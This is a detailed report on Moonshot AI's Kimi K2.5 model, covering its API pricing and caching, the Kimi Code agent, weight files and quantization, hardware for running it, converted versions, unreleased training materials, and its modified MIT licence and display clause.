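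The cached price applied to input that began the same way as a recent request. A language model's internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests start with the same 50,000 tokens, the server can reuse its results for that part and begin work at the first difference. Caching was automatic, but an application that put the current time at the top of its instructions, for example, would change the beginning of every request and lose nearly all of the discount. Placing fixed instructions and documents first and anything that changes last avoids this problem. The reply included a count of cached tokens, so developers could check whether caching was working.

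According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Open Platform*, K2.5 was much cheaper than K2 Turbo, a fast version of K2 that Moonshot launched in August 2025. K2 Turbo originally cost $0.60 for cached input, $2.40 for new input and $10.00 for output. Moonshot cut all three prices on November 6, 2025, with the largest cut, 75%, for cached input. Moonshot AI (2025) told developers that many customers used the API for programming, which needs fast answers and involves sending large amounts of existing code.

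| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Turbo (from November 6, 2025) | $0.15 | $1.15 | $8.00 |
| K2.5 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| K2.6 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 |
| K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 |

All prices are per million tokens.

K2 Turbo's price included extra speed, however. Moonshot AI's model list from K2.5's time gives K2 Turbo's output speed as 60 to 100 tokens per second and doesn't include a fast version of K2.5. A fairer comparison is with the standard version of K2 Thinking, which cost $0.60 for new input and $2.50 for output, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). K2.5's new input cost the same, and its output cost 20% more.

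Prices then rose with each general model. Moonshot AI charged 58% more for new input to K2.6 than to K2.5, and a third more for output. K3 cost five times as much as K2.5 for both new input and output, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained*, though it is a much larger model with a context window four times as long. Moonshot also bills K3 customers separately for storing input in the cache, according to its *Model Pricing*.

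### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent makes 30 calls to K2.5 while fixing a bug. Each call resends the same 50,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 1,000 tokens of new input and produces 1,000 tokens of output. The 50,000 tokens cost the full price in the first call, because they aren't in the cache yet, and the cached price in the other 29.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | With caching | Without caching |
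|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input, first call | 50,000 | $0.030 | $0.030 |
| Repeated input, other 29 calls | 1,450,000 | $0.145 | $0.870 |
| New input | 30,000 | $0.018 | $0.018 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.090 | $0.090 |
| Total | 1,560,000 | $0.283 | $1.008 |

Caching cuts the bill from about $1.01 to $0.28 (72%), but the repeated input still makes up more than half of it. A call costs another 2.5 cents whenever the text is no longer in the server's cache.

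A real agent would usually also resend its earlier steps, so the repeated part would grow by about 2,000 tokens per call. Over 30 calls, this would add 870,000 input tokens, which would cost about 9 cents if the server had cached them all and 52 cents if it had cached none.

One thousand tokens of output per call leaves little room for reasoning. If thinking were on and the model wrote another 10,000 tokens of reasoning in each call, the bill would rise by $0.90 to $1.18, even with perfect caching. For that workload, turning thinking off where it wasn't needed would save more than caching does.

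The original example, with caching, would cost about $0.55 on K2 Turbo at the reduced price and $1.36 at the original price. It would cost $0.43 on K2.6 and about $1.13 on K3, excluding K3's separate charge for cache storage. These figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely.

### What K2.5 cost on a fixed set of tests

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests and adds up the cost. Its Intelligence Index (version 4.0) combines ten tests, including office work, command-line tasks and graduate-level science questions. On the day Moonshot released K2.5, Artificial Analysis reported a cost of $371 to run the index on the model with thinking turned on.

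K2.5 generated about 82 million reasoning tokens in these tests. At $3.00 per million, these cost $246, about two thirds of the total. The input and the answers made up the rest.

K2 Thinking used about 95 million reasoning tokens on the same tests, which would cost about $238 at its output price of $2.50 per million. K2.5's output price was 20% higher, but it used fewer reasoning tokens, so its reasoning cost only about 4% more. GLM-4.7, another Chinese open-weight model, used about 160 million reasoning tokens, nearly twice as many as K2.5, so its output price would have to be about $1.54 per million for its reasoning to cost the same as K2.5's.

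Running the index on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 cost more than four times as much as on K2.5. DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b cost less than a fifth as much as K2.5 but ranked below it. After K2.6 came out, Artificial Analysis still considered K2.5 somewhat expensive for an open-weight model of its size in *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)*, a Portuguese version of its page on the model.

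The $371 figure is a better guide to cost than the price list, but mainly for difficult tasks like those in the index. A customer-service chatbot that gives short answers with thinking off would have far lower output costs, and its total cost would depend more on input prices and caching.

### Kimi Code

People who wanted K2.5 for their own programming could use Kimi Code, a coding agent included in Moonshot's paid memberships, instead of paying by the token. It is mainly a terminal program that can read and edit the files in a project, run commands and search the web. A programmer can ask it to fix a failing test, for example, and it will find the relevant code, change it and run the test again.

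Kimi Code also works inside code editors, and has an extension for Microsoft's VS Code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi CLI*, the instructions for the original program, explains how to connect it to other editors, including Zed and the JetBrains editors, through the Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for linking editors to coding agents. The K2.5 model card recommends Kimi Code as the best agent software for the model, but doesn't compare it with other programs.

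The terminal program's open-source licence is separate from the model's. Moonshot wrote the original program in Python and published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The company has since replaced it with a new program under the MIT licence, which the directory lists in its entry *Kimi Code CLI*. Both licences let anyone change the program and sell the result if they keep the required notices, but neither gives free use of Moonshot's servers.

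Members log in through a browser or create a Kimi Code key, which uses a different address from the ordinary API. When K2.5 was new, Moonshot AI gave each member a quota of requests that reset every seven days, and unused requests expired. Members could also use the quota in the coding agents Claude Code and Roo Code, but only for personal projects. Moonshot told businesses to use the ordinary API and warned that it could suspend members who used the key in other products.

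In April 2026, Kimi Code memberships allowed roughly 300 to 1,200 requests every five hours, depending on the plan, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code membership guide*. The bug fix in the example above takes 30 calls, so even the lower limit would cover ten such fixes. Those ten would cost $2.83 through the API. The cheapest paid membership cost $19 a month, which would pay for 67 fixes through the API. Someone who fixed three such bugs a day would therefore save money with a membership, if the weekly quota was large enough. Someone who used the agent once or twice a week would pay much less through the API.

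Moonshot later changed how it counted usage. By July 2026, Kimi Code credits were separate from those for other membership features, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code Benefits*. *Kimi Code Overview* now lists versions of K3, K2.8 and K2.7 Code, but no longer K2.5. The K2.8 option is named `kimi-for-coding`. Because that name has no version number, Moonshot can replace the model behind it without members having to change their settings, or necessarily noticing. The API name `kimi-k2.5` identified the model developers were paying for, but they had to change it to use a newer one.

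## What the published weight files contain and what it takes to run them

Anyone can download K2.5 from Moonshot's Hugging Face page. The files there take up 595 GB, as Willison noted on release day. The download takes about 80 minutes over a 1-gigabit connection and 13 hours over a 100-megabit one.

### The files

Nearly all of the 595 GB is weights. Moonshot AI's file list shows one weight file of 995 MB and dozens of 9.81 GB each. These sizes suggest one file per layer, with sixty 9.81 GB files for the 60 mixture-of-experts layers and the 995 MB file for the dense layer. The remaining 5 GB or so is about right for the vision encoder and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

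Most of the other files are only a few kilobytes. They include the model card, the licence, a deployment guide, configuration files that give the model's dimensions, and the Python code that carries out its calculations. One code file has DeepSeek's name in it because K2.5's language model follows the design of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs Moonshot's code on the user's machine, so users must first turn on the `trust_remote_code` setting. A cautious organisation would read the code and keep a fixed copy.

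The repository also includes a chat template, which turns a list of messages into the single text that the model reads, with special markers between messages. On January 29, two days after release, Kimi Team corrected the marker that introduces an image or video and removed a default system prompt that could confuse users. Anyone who had downloaded the model before then needed the new template, but not new weights.

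### How a trillion weights fit into 595 GB

A trillion weights would take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, a common size. Moonshot stores most of K2.5's weights in four bits (INT4), and a trillion weights of that size would take up 500 GB.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. To cover a wider range, Moonshot divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores a scaling factor for each group, according to NVIDIA. The software recovers a weight by multiplying its four-bit integer by the group's factor. If the factor is 0.005, for example, a weight of 0.0234 becomes the integer 5, which the software reads as 0.025.

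Rounding a finished model this way can make it perform worse. The loss is often greater in models that write long reasoning, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model card of K2.5's predecessor. Moonshot therefore applied the rounding during K2 Thinking's post-training, so the weights could adapt to it. This method, called quantization-aware training, roughly doubled the model's generation speed, and Moonshot also used it for K2.5.

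Moonshot probably chose integers because of the chips it could get. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can calculate directly with four-bit floating-point numbers, but US export restrictions keep them out of China. Chinese labs design for the older Hopper generation instead, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* by Baseten, a company that hosts models.

Only the expert weights are stored in four bits, but they make up nearly all of the model's weights. The total below assumes that the scaling factors and everything else use 16 bits.

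| Part | Numbers stored | Bits each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert weights | 1,015 billion | 4 | 507 GB |
| Scaling factors | 32 billion | 16 | 63 GB |
| Everything else | 12 billion | 16 | 24 GB |
| Total | | | 595 GB |

The size of the last part is 595 GB minus the other two, and the sizes are rounded. In a single layer, the 384 experts and their scaling factors take up 9.51 GB of a 9.81 GB file, which leaves 0.3 GB for the attention mechanism and the shared expert.

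### Why Hugging Face counted 171 billion parameters

Soon after release, a user on Moonshot AI's discussion page cited Hugging Face's automatic count to complain that K2.5 had 171 billion parameters, not the 1 trillion on the model card. Another user replied that INT4 probably caused the discrepancy, and the arithmetic supports this.

The files pack eight four-bit weights into each 32-bit integer, so a program that counts each integer as one parameter counts the 1,015 billion weights as 127 billion. Adding the 32 billion scaling factors and the 12 billion other numbers brings its total to 171 billion parameters.

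Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page later listed K2.5 at 1.1 trillion parameters. This figure appears to include the scaling factors as well as the unpacked weights, which together come to 1.06 trillion. The same page lists K2 Thinking, another INT4 model, at 1.1 trillion and the earlier K2 Instruct at 1 trillion.

### Running it on a server

The standard example in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5 Deployment Guide* is one server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Each has 141 GB of memory, so together they have nearly twice what the weights need. Moonshot recommends three programs for running the model, including vLLM, whose developers tested it on the same hardware. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5* lists about 640 GB of total GPU memory as an alternative and includes instructions for eight AMD data-centre GPUs.

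vLLM splits each layer across the eight GPUs, which work on their parts at the same time and then combine the results. The vision encoder is too small to benefit from this, so vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5 Usage Guide* recommends giving each GPU its own copy. SGLang, the second program, works in a similar way, and SGLang's *Kimi K2.5* includes a tool that writes the start-up command for the user's hardware.

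The memory left after loading the weights limits how much text the server can handle, because it must hold the cached results for every token. In DeepSeek-V3's design, the cache stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. Over 61 layers, at 16 bits each, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, or 18 GB for a conversation that fills K2.5's context window. Software that splits the model across GPUs may keep a copy of this cache on each one. A 640 GB server has only about 45 GB to spare, so it suits short conversations much better than long ones.

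Storing the cache in eight bits halves its size. On AMD's MI355X GPUs, this let vLLM process 27% more tokens per second in a test with long inputs, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't change. vLLM can also speed up K2.5 with a small companion model that predicts the next three tokens. K2.5 checks all three at once, which is faster than producing them one at a time.

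KTransformers, the third program, is for machines with less GPU memory. It runs some experts on the GPUs and the rest on the CPUs, from ordinary memory. Moonshot AI's example uses eight NVIDIA L20s, which are cheaper GPUs, and two Intel CPUs. This setup reads input at 640 tokens per second, so 50,000 tokens of code would take 78 seconds. With 48 requests running, it writes 24.5 tokens per second. That is probably the total for all requests, which would give each one about half a token per second. The example limits all the requests together to 50,000 tokens, less than a fifth of one full context window.

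Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. The cheapest way is usually LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Moonshot's guide lists a speed of 44.55 tokens per second on two NVIDIA 4090 gaming GPUs, so training on a million tokens of examples would take a little over six hours. But the machine also needs nearly 2,000 GB of ordinary memory, perhaps because the software expands the weights to 16 bits.

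### Running it on a desk

On release day, Willison expected that two Mac Studios, each with 512 GB of memory and costing $10,000, could run K2.5, because such a pair had run earlier K2 models. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* later reported about 21 tokens per second on this setup. The figure comes second-hand from tests on a programmers' forum, but it is plausible. A user's guide to K2.7 Code, a later Moonshot model, reports almost the same speed on two Macs in *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios @20.1 tok/s average*.

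Speed depends heavily on how the machines are connected. In Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, the original K2 ran at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and at 25 when the Macs could read each other's memory directly.

At 21 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 24 seconds, which is faster than most people read. A competition mathematics problem that needs 25,000 tokens of reasoning takes 20 minutes. Two Macs can therefore serve one person who is willing to wait, or a few people who take turns, but not a public website.

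They also make little sense as a way to save money, though privacy and control are better reasons to buy them. Running nonstop for a year, the pair would generate about 660 million tokens, which would have cost just under $2,000 at Moonshot's API price for K2.5 output. The $20,000 machines would take ten years to pay for themselves on output alone, not counting electricity.

A data-centre server can produce more text in total by handling many requests at once, though each user may wait longer. In *Kimi K2.5*, a test by the cloud company Vultr on eight AMD GPUs, total output rose from 51 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests to 444 with 200, or about 2 tokens per second for each of the 200 requests. Vultr tested only one set-up, so Moonshot's own servers may have been much faster.

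In March, Willison (2026) described a user's report of running K2.5 on a much smaller machine, a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. The laptop kept the experts on its internal drive and loaded those it needed for each token. In Moonshot's format, the experts for one token take up about 12 GB, so this is likely to be slow even with a fast drive.

Desktop hardware has since improved. By October 2026, four of the newest Mac Studios could run Muse Spark Open, a model with nearly a trillion parameters, at more than 36 tokens per second, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026).

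### Converted versions

Other organisations have converted the weights to suit different hardware. Moonshot AI published K2.5 only in INT4, so these versions start from already rounded weights. Users asked on Moonshot's discussion page for a 16-bit version. Unpacking the INT4 files produces one, but doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding.

NVIDIA (2026) released a version for its Blackwell chips on February 2. It uses NVFP4, a four-bit floating-point format, for both the weights and the intermediate results. The company's example runs it on four GPUs instead of eight. NVIDIA tested both the original files and its own version, so its results also provide an outside check on Moonshot's scores.

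| Test | Moonshot's score | NVIDIA's test of the original | NVIDIA's NVFP4 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.1% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

The original files came within one point of Moonshot's scores on all four tests, so the public download seems to be as capable as the model that Moonshot tested. The NVFP4 version scored higher than the original on two tests and lower on two, by a point or less each time. These differences look like chance. All four tests use text and none involves a long task with tools, so the conversion could still have hurt performance on other kinds of tasks.

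AMD (2026) made its own NVFP4 version, which its chips run by emulating the format. This version scored 92.87% on GSM8K and the original scored 93.56%, a difference of about nine questions out of 1,319. AMD also has a version in a related format, MXFP4, and vLLM reports a GSM8K score of 96.97% for it. That is higher than AMD's score for the original, probably because the two tests used different settings, since conversion is unlikely to have improved the model.

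vLLM's guide to running K2.5 on Huawei's Ascend chips describes a version with four-bit weights and eight-bit intermediate results that fits on one 16-chip server. The research group ISTA-DASLab went further with *Kimi-K2.5-P48-NVFP4-W4A4-Preview*, an early release that combines NVFP4 with setting half of the expert weights to zero in a fixed pattern, and Blackwell chips can skip those zeros.

The smallest versions are for people without a large server. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF* recommends at least 240 GB of memory, which leaves less than two bits per weight on average. With 256 GB of ordinary memory and a 16 GB GPU, Unsloth expects at least 5 tokens per second. For the best results, it recommends a larger version that needs more than 380 GB. Unsloth's versions couldn't process images when it published this advice. They also discard far more information than NVIDIA's version, so NVIDIA's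 scores can't be used to judge their quality.

### What the download lacks compared with Moonshot's service

The download, like the API, doesn't include Kimi's Agent tools or the software that runs an Agent Swarm, but the model can still plan work for several agents. Willison used a third-party chat page to ask K2.5 to divide a small software project among ten coding agents. It produced ten realistic tasks and identified which depended on others. This was a single trial, and no agents carried out the plan.

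Even ordinary tool calls need the right settings. The server has to recognise each call in the model's text and convert it into a form an application can use. Operators of vLLM and SGLang turn this on with a start-up option. In several threads on Moonshot AI's discussion page, users report tool calls that were in the wrong format or that the software failed to recognise.

Video input was also missing at release, although the model had trained on video. Kimi Team report a score of 75.9% on LVBench, a test of long-video understanding, with more than 2,000 frames as input. The download includes the vision encoder, but vLLM and SGLang didn't yet support video for K2.5. People who ran the model themselves could send it images, or perhaps still frames extracted from a video. Those frames would take up more of the context window, because they wouldn't get the compression the model applies to video.

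### What Moonshot did not publish

Moonshot has published K2.5's finished weights, a technical paper, a model card and enough information about the hardware architecture, according to a European Open Source AI Index entry last updated in spring 2026. It has not released the training data, training code or base model, which limits what outsiders can do with K2.5.

Without the training data, outsiders can't check whether K2.5 had already seen the questions in its tests. Kimi Team blocked the model's access to Hugging Face during the Humanity's Last Exam test so that it couldn't look up the answers, but some may have been in its training data. Authors can't find out whether Moonshot used their work, because the technical report lists only broad types of data, such as image captions, screenshots, videos and code. According to the report, Moonshot generated many of the example answers with K2,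 K2 Thinking and private in-house models, so an outsider couldn't recreate those answers even with the same questions.

The missing training code makes Moonshot's methods harder to check. One of them, Toggle, is meant to shorten the model's reasoning by alternating between two phases of training. In the first, a correct answer to a problem the model usually solves earns a reward only if it stays within a length limit. In the second, the model can write as much as it needs. Kimi Team report that Toggle cut K2 Thinking's output by 25–30% with almost no loss of accuracy. Other researchers can write their own version from the formula in the report, but if it fails, they can't easily tell whether the method is weak or they missed a detail.

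Moonshot has published K2's base model but not K2.5's, so researchers can't compare K2.5 before and after post-training to see which behaviours, such as refusing certain requests, post-training introduced. Companies that want K2.5 to behave differently have to further train the version Moonshot has already post-trained. They could start from K2's base model instead, but it can't process images and lacks K2.5's additional 15 trillion tokens of training.

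The absence also prevents a direct test of one of the report's more surprising claims, that K2.5 learned to reason about images and use tools on them from example answers that contained only text. In early experiments, adding examples with images gave much worse results. Kimi Team suggests that the base model had already learned to connect images with words, and that they didn't have enough good image examples. Another lab would need to train two copies of K2.5's base model, one with the image examples and one without, to check this.

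## What the licence text permits and requires

Moonshot released K2.5 under what it calls a Modified MIT License. The original MIT License lets people use software with almost no conditions. Moonshot kept its wording and added one sentence, the display clause, which requires large commercial users to show the model's name. The company first used this text for K2, in Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025). Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes K2.5's version of the clause, which differs from K2's only in the name that users must show.

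### Permissions, notice and liability

The licence gives anyone who obtains a copy permission, free of charge, to use, change, share, sublicense and sell it, and to combine it with other software. A company can therefore run K2.5 on its own servers, train it further, build it into a product or charge for access. It can also sublicense these rights to its customers under its own contract. It doesn't have to ask Moonshot or publish its changes. The licence doesn't exclude any country, industry or purpose, including training a competing model. It has no end date, so it still applied after Moonshot retired K2.5 from its API.

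The MIT wording covers "software and associated documentation files", which doesn't obviously include the model's trillion weights. But Moonshot's model card places both the code and the weights under the licence, according to a copy from FriendliAI, a model-hosting company.

It is unclear whether people need a licence for model weights at all. A copyright licence can impose conditions because copying without permission would be illegal. If weights don't qualify for copyright, people could copy them without accepting the conditions, and to enforce them Moonshot would have to argue that downloading the files created a contract. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on this in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* and expects the legal system to settle it over time. Most companies will probably follow the licence anyway, since it requires so little.

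The original MIT text requires only that the copyright notice and the permission text go with every copy or substantial part of the software. Someone who posts a compressed version of K2.5 can meet this requirement by leaving the licence file in the folder. A host that returns only the model's answers gives its customers no copy, so it doesn't have to pass on the notice.

Under the last part of the MIT text, Moonshot supplies the model "as is", without any warranty that it suits a particular purpose or doesn't infringe anyone's rights, and accepts no liability for claims that arise from its use. If K2.5 deletes a customer's records, or a novelist sues over a passage that the model reproduced, the company that used the model can't expect Moonshot to pay. Some countries limit such exclusions, particularly for harm to consumers.

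### The display clause

The added sentence applies to commercial products and services that use K2.5, or a derivative work of it, and that have either:

- more than 100 million monthly active users, or
- more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or the equivalent in another currency.

Passing one threshold is enough. The company must then "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" on the product's user interface.

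The user and revenue thresholds apply to different kinds of products. A free app can have 100 million users and earn very little, while a business program with 10,000 customers can pass $20 million in monthly revenue if each pays a little over $2,000 a month. That is $240 million a year, so few start-ups will reach it soon.

A company above a threshold owes Moonshot no money and doesn't need its approval. The sentence sets no penalty or grace period. It also leaves open whether a toy shop's app that passes $20 million in revenue only in December could remove the name in January.

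### Four invented users

Suppose a hospital that earns $60 million a month runs K2.5 on its own servers to summarise patients' records for its doctors. It doesn't sell the summaries, so the tool is probably not a commercial product and the display clause doesn't apply. A strict reader could object that the hospital sells medical care and uses the model for that service. Even then, it is unclear what the hospital would have to do, because medical care has no user interface. The liability exclusion matters more here, because the hospital has no promise from Moonshot to rely on if a summary omits an allergy.

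A start-up with 40,000 subscribers paying $10 a month earns $400,000 a month, a fiftieth of the revenue threshold. It can build its whole product on K2.5 without mentioning Kimi. But if it installs the weights on a client's servers, it has to include the licence text.

As worded, the K2.5 licence applies its thresholds to the product or service that uses the model, not to the company as a whole. A retailer with $2 billion in monthly revenue could therefore use K2.5 in a garden-planning app that earns $500,000 without showing the model's name. Mistral's "modified MIT" licence for Devstral 2, a coding model, sets a company-wide limit instead. As Willison quotes it, that licence gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, so the retailer could not use Devstral 2 under those terms, even in the garden app. With K2.5, the retailer would have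 to show the name only if it put the model into something larger, such as the search box of its main online shop. The shop's revenue would then probably count, even though the search box earns nothing by itself.

The licence allows a firm to train K2.5 further on insurance claims, sell the result under its own brand and keep the new weights private. The requirement to display the model's name also covers derivative works, so if the product earns $25 million a month, the firm must show "Kimi K2.5" as well as its own brand. A similar case led to a public dispute over Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor.

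### Where the text is unclear

Specialists noticed problems with the wording within days of K2's release. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative but writing in a personal capacity, asked about the clause on the organisation's licence mailing list, in a thread titled *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025). Badgeware is software whose licence makes users display its maker's name or logo.

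Fontana (2025), who works at the software company Red Hat, replied that he didn't know what it means for the model to be "used for" a product. Duan (2025) gave the example of a developer who cleans a dataset with Kimi and then trains a different model on it, and asked whether the developer has used Kimi for the new model. If "used for" is read broadly, a company might have to credit K2.5 in a product that doesn't contain it.

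Counting revenue by product requires deciding what counts as one product. A company might sell an office suite as one subscription and use K2.5 in one of its twenty features. The suite seems the more natural unit because it is what customers buy, but a company that wanted to avoid the clause could argue that the product is the feature. Duan also asked how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing. If thirty companies build on the same sublicensed copy and each has 5 million users, they have 150 million users together. But the clause refers to "your" products, so each company probably counts only its own users.

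The licence does not define "prominently". A name beside the text box where users type would surely qualify, a line at the foot of every screen might, and a name on the last page of the legal notices surely would not. Fontana wondered whether a company could just state that it had used Kimi, or whether it had to present Kimi as if it were the product's brand. Some products have no screen. Landley (2025) asked what would happen if a developer turned a product with an interface into a library (code that other programs call) and someone else then built an interface for it.

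The clause is even harder to apply to a host's customers. The licence grants rights to people who obtain a copy of the model, but a company that only sends requests to a host's API never obtains one and may not have seen the licence. This is a good argument that the clause doesn't bind the company directly. However, the company does use K2.5 for its product, and if the clause didn't cover such use, a large company could avoid it by using a host instead of downloading the model. A host can remove the doubt by including the display requirement in its contract with customers. The host's own service can also pass a threshold, but a host that lists "Kimi K2.5" in its catalogue already shows the name.

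The licence doesn't mention the model's outputs. A report that K2.5 writes contains none of its weights, so it is probably not a derivative work, and its owner can sell it without showing the name. The answer is less certain for a model trained on millions of K2.5's answers, which may behave much like K2.5 without containing any of its weights. Duan asked what "derivative works" means in this licence. The text doesn't forbid such training, so the only open question is whether a successful product built this way would have to show the name.

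A company near the thresholds can avoid most of these questions by showing "Kimi K2.5" where users will see it. This takes almost no engineering work, but some companies don't want customers to know whose model they use.

### The dispute over "open source"

Moonshot called K2.5 open source at launch, and NVIDIA did the same when it listed the model. Whether the term fits depends on both the licence and what else Moonshot released.

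The usual standard for open-source software licences is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). The original MIT License meets all ten of its criteria, but the display clause raises doubts about whether Kimi K2.5's licence meets three of them. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, criterion 6 forbids restrictions on particular fields of use, including business, and criterion 10 forbids conditions that depend on a particular technology or style of interface.

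Fleming (2025) argued on the mailing list that the clause breaks criterion 6, criterion 10 or both, because a product without a user interface can't comply. He thought the clause would be acceptable if it applied only to products with a user interface. Fontana also suspected that the clause fails the definition, but he was less sure that this change would fix it, since the clause would still single out large companies. He pointed out that open-source licences can treat some users differently. For example, version 2 of the GNU General Public License gives people who distribute software non-commercially an extra way to meet its source code requirement.

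Programmers had a similar argument about K2 on the forum Hacker News. The user satvikpendem wrote that the model was not open source because the licence places extra restrictions on users above a certain size. Another user defended the clause, arguing that developers shouldn't have to release their work on terms they aren't comfortable with. A third, ensignavenger, replied that any clause that treats people differently by revenue is discriminatory, so a licence containing one cannot be open source.

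The duty can reasonably be considered light, because most users will never reach the thresholds, and those who do keep all their rights and only have to add a name to a screen. ScanCode LicenseDB, a licence database, files the text under "Permissive", its category for licences with few requirements. The Open Source Initiative has also approved a licence with a display requirement, the Common Public Attribution License. But the definition has no exception for restrictions that are easy to follow, so a light duty can still breach it. The objection about interfaces seems the strongest of the three, because it follows from the clause's wording. The objection about discrimination is more debatable, because large companies that comply lose no permissions.

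The clause could also cause trouble for Moonshot. Berkus (2025) thought it unwise for a company that wants to keep control of its trademark. Moonshot gets free advertising from successful products, but it has told companies it may never have dealt with to put its name on whatever they build.

K2.5 would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI even under a different licence, because Moonshot withheld the training code and described the data only in broad terms. The definition requires enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, even when a company calls only its weights "open source".

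| Requirement | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|
| Freedom to share and sell copies (software definition) | Meets it |
| Freedom to modify and share modified versions (software definition) | Meets it |
| No discrimination against groups or fields of use (software definition) | Disputed, because of the thresholds |
| No condition tied to a style of interface (software definition) | Probably fails |
| Published parameters on approved terms (AI definition) | Published, but not on approved terms |
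| Detailed information about training data (AI definition) | Fails |
| Complete training code (AI definition) | Fails |

These are not official findings, since Maffulli didn't request a formal review of the licence and the Open Source Initiative doesn't certify individual AI systems. Volunteers who tested the AI definition found that a few models met it, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Mistral's Mixtral failed even though it uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

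Moonshot's wording has since become more exact. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the company's materials for K3 consistently use "open weight" instead of "open source".

The term also has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act exempts the maker of a general-purpose model from some documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that such a licence may require attribution but may not impose restrictions such as user-size thresholds. K2.5's clause combines the two by imposing an attribution duty that starts at a certain size. The European Commission's example of a forbidden threshold is one above which users need an additional licence. K2.5's users never need one, so Moonshot would have a fair argument that the model qualifies for the exemption.

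The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. At the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the limit, not counting post-training. The EU's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's because it requires public weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code.

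### Terms that hosts add

People who use K2.5 through a host also have to follow the host's terms. According to NVIDIA's listing, the NVIDIA API Trial Terms of Service govern the trial service, and the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement governs use of the model. The listing gives Moonshot's Modified MIT License last, under "Additional Information".

NVIDIA can do this because Moonshot's licence lets others sublicense the model and doesn't require them to pass it on under the same terms. A developer who tries K2.5 on NVIDIA's servers can therefore have different rights to the model from one who downloads it from Moonshot. The first developer can still download Moonshot's files and use them under Moonshot's licence, because NVIDIA's terms don't take away the permissions it grants. It is unclear from the listing whether NVIDIA's customers have to follow the display clause.

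A host's terms can be much stricter than Moonshot's. Databricks, a data and AI company, bars customers from using its Kimi models or their output to build or train a product that competes with them. It can also suspend customers it reasonably suspects of breaking its rules. Databricks doesn't specify which Kimi versions these terms cover. K2.5's own licence has no such ban, so a company that wanted to train a competing model with K2.5 could run the weights itself or use a host that allows it.

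### What changed with Kimi K3

When Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026, it replaced the modified MIT text with a new Kimi K3 License. The new licence kept the display clause and its two thresholds. Its main addition concerns "Model as a Service" businesses, Moonshot AI's term for hosts that give other people access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. The term doesn't cover ordinary apps with a model built into particular features, or services that only relay requests to another company's model.

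If such a business and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. This limit is one twelfth of the threshold in the display clause, which is $20 million a month. It applies to all of the corporate group's revenue, not just revenue from one product.

| Issue | K2 and K2.5 | K3 |
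|---|---|---|
| Display thresholds | More than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same |
| Name to display | "Kimi K2" or "Kimi K2.5" | "Kimi K3" |
| Agreement for hosts | None | Required above $20 million in 12 months |
| Internal use | Not mentioned | Exempt from the display duty and the agreement |
| Use through a host | Not mentioned | Exempt through Moonshot or its certified partners |
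| Weights | Not mentioned in the licence text | Part of the licensed "Software" |
| Outputs | Not mentioned | Included in the exclusion of warranties |

The K3 licence settles some questions that K2.5's licence leaves open. The hospital would be exempt if only its staff saw the summaries. However, the licence defines internal use as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties, so letters to patients might end the exemption. Customers of certified hosts don't have to show the name, which implies that customers of other hosts might have to. These terms apply only to K3. They suggest what Moonshot wanted by July 2026, but they don't change what it allowed in January.

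Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that almost every cloud platform that resells models is large enough to need the agreement, and expects Moonshot to get a share of the revenue. Despite the requirement, Willison reported that OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many hosts, already offered K3 from seven providers on the day the weights were released. Most charged the same price as Moonshot.

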